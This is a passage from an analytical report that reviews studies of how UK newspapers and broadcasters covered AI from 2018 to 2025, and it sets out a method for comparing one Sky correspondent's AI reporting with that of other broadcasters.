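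In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, noted that he spoke after a week of warnings from MI6 and the prime minister. Sunak had objected for a different reason in 2023, when he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Reynolds's position may still be compatible with the October clause, since a power to test models when ministers choose is weaker than a rule requiring companies to have every frontier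 model tested.

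## Studies of how the UK press has presented AI

British newspapers were writing about AI and human extinction years before the Bletchley summit, and about AI's effects on jobs, privacy and national security before ChatGPT existed. The three-stage account is therefore doubtful even as a description of the press. The evidence comes from content analyses, which sort a defined set of news items into categories and count or compare them. Searches found none that compares UK coverage before and after the summit, and none that covers British television news. Anyone tracing press coverage from 2023 to 2025 has to combine studies with different samples and categories.

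### Industry-led coverage in 2018

The usual starting point is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford. They examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK news outlets, both counting articles and reading them more closely. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

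The main source for Manthorpe's November 2025 article runs an AI company. Going by these figures, that would have been an ordinary choice in 2018. But one article can't show how often he relied on the industry, and searches found no repeat of the count for 2025. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) summarises a March 2026 conference where Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center made a similar complaint, saying that much of the coverage consisted of "big tech narratives" that made AI seem scary and complicated. This was a panellist's impression, and she was not talking only about Britain. Brennen had objected to journalists repeating companies' claims about how useful AI would be, whereas Kao thought frightening stories could be company narratives too.

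Brennen and Nielsen also found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. These subjects were in the news five years before the summit, though the three-stage account places most of them after it, in the last stage.

### Danger in the headlines, January to May 2023

ChatGPT brought far more coverage and a more worried tone. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) searched a newspaper database for UK headlines published between 1 January and 30 May 2023, and collected 671 that named AI, ChatGPT or a related term. They grouped headlines with similar meanings into six themes, without fixing the categories in advance.

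| Theme | Headlines | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% | AI will put a quarter of jobs at risk (Daily Mail) |
| Explanation | 173 | 26% | Microsoft adds ChatGPT-like technology to Bing (Independent) |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% | An AI "doctor" is kinder than a GP (Daily Mail) |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% | A chatbot fails a French philosophy exam (The Times) |
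| Experiment | 28 | 4% | A journalist uses ChatGPT as a secretary for a week (Telegraph) |
| Humour | 24 | 4% | ChatGPT writes a comedy routine about Grimsby (Grimsby Telegraph) |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% | "Me, myself and AI" (Liverpool Echo) |

Roe and Perkins called the overall picture "at times paradoxical", because the same newspapers presented AI as both a solution to society's problems and an imminent threat to society. There were almost three headlines about impending danger for every one about a positive use. Unlike Brennen and Nielsen, they found little difference between left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

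The 37% figure covers more than existential risk. The danger theme includes both Musk's warning of "annihilation" and the Daily Mail's headline about jobs, which belongs under economics in the three-stage account. The coding is also inconsistent in places. The philosophy exam headline comes from The Times, but the published totals show no headlines of that kind in that paper.

The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. Roe and Perkins did not break the themes down by month, so the share of coverage about danger may have grown or stayed the same. They recommended longer studies of how the coverage changed.

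Manthorpe's February 2023 podcast about Bing seems closest to the explanation theme, and the Independent's headline was about the same product. This is slight evidence that his coverage resembled that of many newspapers that month. The podcast would not have qualified for the sample even if it had been a newspaper article, because neither "Search engine wars" nor "Battle of the chatbots" contains any of the required terms.

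### Extinction stories before the summit

In June 2023 Brigitte Nerlich searched UK newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200, the earliest from 2007. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), her post on a University of Nottingham blog, traces the theme through the launch of a Cambridge research centre in 2012, warnings from Stephen Hawking and Musk in the mid-2010s, and a sharp increase in 2023. Her survey was informal and had no fixed categories, so it is good evidence that the theme was old but doesn't measure how fast it grew.

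Horváthová's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), found 196 relevant newspaper articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release, almost as many as Nerlich had found over 16 years. Much of the difference in frequency could come from the searches, because Horváthová used more search terms and counted autonomous weapons as part of the subject. Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing.

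Horváthová then analysed five articles in detail, chosen to cover a range of approaches. They tended to quote an influential person's warning and then move on to something else, such as regulation or the Scottish economy, without explaining how AI might cause extinction. Five articles are too few to show what was typical of the press, and Horváthová acknowledges having opposed the focus on distant dangers from the start. But the pattern matters for anyone counting articles, because a keyword search would treat a story with one alarming quotation the same as a story entirely about extinction.

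The nearest thing to a before-and-after study splits the coverage at ChatGPT's launch rather than at the summit. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months on either side of the launch on 30 November 2022. Software labelled each of about 49,000 sentences with the kind of situation it described. For example, it would label a sentence about artists warning against AI images as a "warning", with the artists as the speakers. The researchers compared how often each kind appeared before and after the launch, and read samples of the sentences about danger.

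Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage of AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch and that AI became more closely associated with danger. They don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. Only five of the 18 news sites they studied were British, and the main results combine them with American and Indian sites, so the British press may have changed by more or less than the average.

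Roe and Perkins, Horváthová, and Ryazanov and colleagues all stopped collecting articles on 30 or 31 May 2023. The extinction statement that Sunak later quoted came out on 30 May, so their samples miss nearly all of the reaction to it and can't show whether or when newspapers lost interest in extinction. But they do show that alarm about AI was common in the press by that spring. If Manthorpe's reporting followed the same pattern, some of his work on existential risk should date from then, well before the summit in November.

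### Which risks led, 2022 to 2024

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the largest UK sample and covers a much later period. It compares coverage in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and was presented at an AI ethics conference run by two computing societies, AAAI and ACM.

The researchers searched for articles using 40 terms, from "chatbot" to "facial recognition", and downloaded those that didn't require a subscription or sign-up. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise each harmful effect, and sort the summaries into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. The researchers had sorted 300 of the effects by hand, and the model's agreement with their sorting was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

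The UK part of the sample contained 2,114 articles that reported at least one harmful effect. Of these, 38.0% covered malicious use, 36.8% socioeconomic and environmental harm, 21.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 18.4% misinformation. Problems in how people use AI, such as relying on it too much, appeared in 10.8%. The categories overlap because one article could report several risks. The percentages exclude articles that reported no harm, so they don't show how negative the coverage was overall.

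Malicious use ranked first by only 25 articles, so a different mix of newspapers could easily have reversed the top two. The Guardian supplied 38% of the UK articles, more than the Telegraph, the Independent and The Times combined, according to the extended version of *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

British government policy is probably not the main reason malicious use was so prominent. Sunak had put weapons, terrorism and fraud ahead of losing control of AI, but malicious use had a slightly larger share in Australia, which did not host the summit. The category is also very broad, covering scams, sexual images and students' plagiarism as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

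Existential risk falls under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", together with ordinary unreliability, rather than in a category of its own. In the American articles, this category included both left-leaning outlets' complaints about ChatGPT's crude safeguards and right-leaning outlets' fears of human extinction. A reporter could therefore switch entirely from one subject to the other without changing the category's count.

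The biggest problem for measuring change is that Allaham and colleagues report a single total for the whole period, combining 22 months before the summit with 12 months that began as it opened. Splitting their articles by date would produce something close to the missing before-and-after study, although their categories would still not show what happened to coverage of existential risk.

### Coverage around the summit

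Two smaller studies include coverage from the weeks after Bletchley. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) examined 240 UK articles about generative AI published between 13 March and 31 December 2023. Graves-Sandriman read 20 closely to identify themes, searched all 240 for words associated with each theme, and checked the words in context.

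Words presenting the technology as revolutionary appeared in 64% of the articles. The two main concerns were misinformation and the threat to humanity's existence. The articles used more positive words than negative ones, but mentioned concerns more often than benefits. Excitement about a new product, a present harm and fear of extinction were therefore all prominent in the same ten months, which suggests that the coverage did not move from one to the next in stages. Graves-Sandriman did not compare the articles from before and after the summit, so a shift within the period could have gone unnoticed.

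Leotescu (2026), *Media Representations of AI*, is the only study found that focuses on a British broadcaster. Leotescu collected about 60 written articles from the BBC's website from December 2023 and January 2024. The largest group, 23 articles, was about AI research and development. Eight were about particular AI tools, six about regulation and five about jobs. Several reported medical uses, including a system for detecting lung cancer at Ipswich Hospital. Leotescu does not list existential risk among the main topics. This suggests that the BBC's written coverage was fairly routine a month after the summit, but there is no matching sample from earlier in 2023 to show whether it had changed.

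### Why these studies do not measure Manthorpe

None of the samples extends into 2025, the year of Manthorpe's only substantial article. Most consist of newspaper articles or headlines, but much of a television correspondent's work is spoken. Graves-Sandriman excluded news transcripts, and Leotescu left out items with video or audio. Newspapers also publish opinion pieces, including at least one of the five articles Horváthová analysed, but broadcasters have to be impartial. A difference between Manthorpe and the newspapers might therefore reflect the rules of television more than his own judgment.

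Even a perfect study of the national press would be hard to compare with one reporter's work. Coverage across the press can change because editors hire different people, or because political reporters start covering a subject that technology reporters used to cover, without any reporter changing their approach. At Sky, if Clarke took the stories about regulation and Nachiappan took the summit, Manthorpe's list of stories would look unusual even if the channel's coverage was typical.

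Specialist journalists can also write a noticeable share of the press coverage they are being compared with. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research which found that one American journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets. Their own data can't show how much each journalist wrote because they did not collect authors' names.

### What a fair comparison would need

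A fair comparison would need all of Manthorpe's AI coverage from 2023 to 2025, including television reports, articles and podcasts. Public searches found only two items from those years, so a researcher would probably need Sky's own archive. The researcher would then compare his coverage with AI items by correspondents at other UK broadcasters, such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, matched by format and year.

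The researcher would code every item for new products, existential risk, security, economics and concrete harms. An item could fit several categories, but the researcher would record which one it was mainly about, so that a passing quotation from Musk did not count as a report on extinction. The researcher would also need to record whether each claim came from the reporter or a source, and to code headlines separately. At least two people should code the items independently, preferably without knowing who made them, and report how often they agreed.

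Matching reports on the same event, such as the release of DeepSeek, would show whether Manthorpe treated it differently from his rivals. But it would hide differences in which events each reporter chose to cover, and that choice is part of framing. The study would also need to compare the share of each reporter's AI work that went to each subject in each year.

The important measure is then how much more or less Manthorpe changed than the other broadcasters. Suppose existential risk fell from 40% of his AI items in 2023 to 10% in 2025, a drop of 30 percentage points. If it fell from 35% to 10% at the other broadcasters, 25 of his 30 points would be part of a general shift and only five would be particular to him. A general shift would not prove that broadcasters were following the government, since a new model or a cyberattack could change the news and official policy at the same time.

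A small number of items would make any change hard to interpret. If Manthorpe made 20 AI items a year, a fall from eight about existential risk to four would halve their share, but a few assignments from editors could easily explain it. Yearly totals would also obscure any change after the November 2023 summit, because ten months of that year came before it. The researcher should record the exact date of each item and compare the months before and after the summit, then do the same for February 2025, when ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute.
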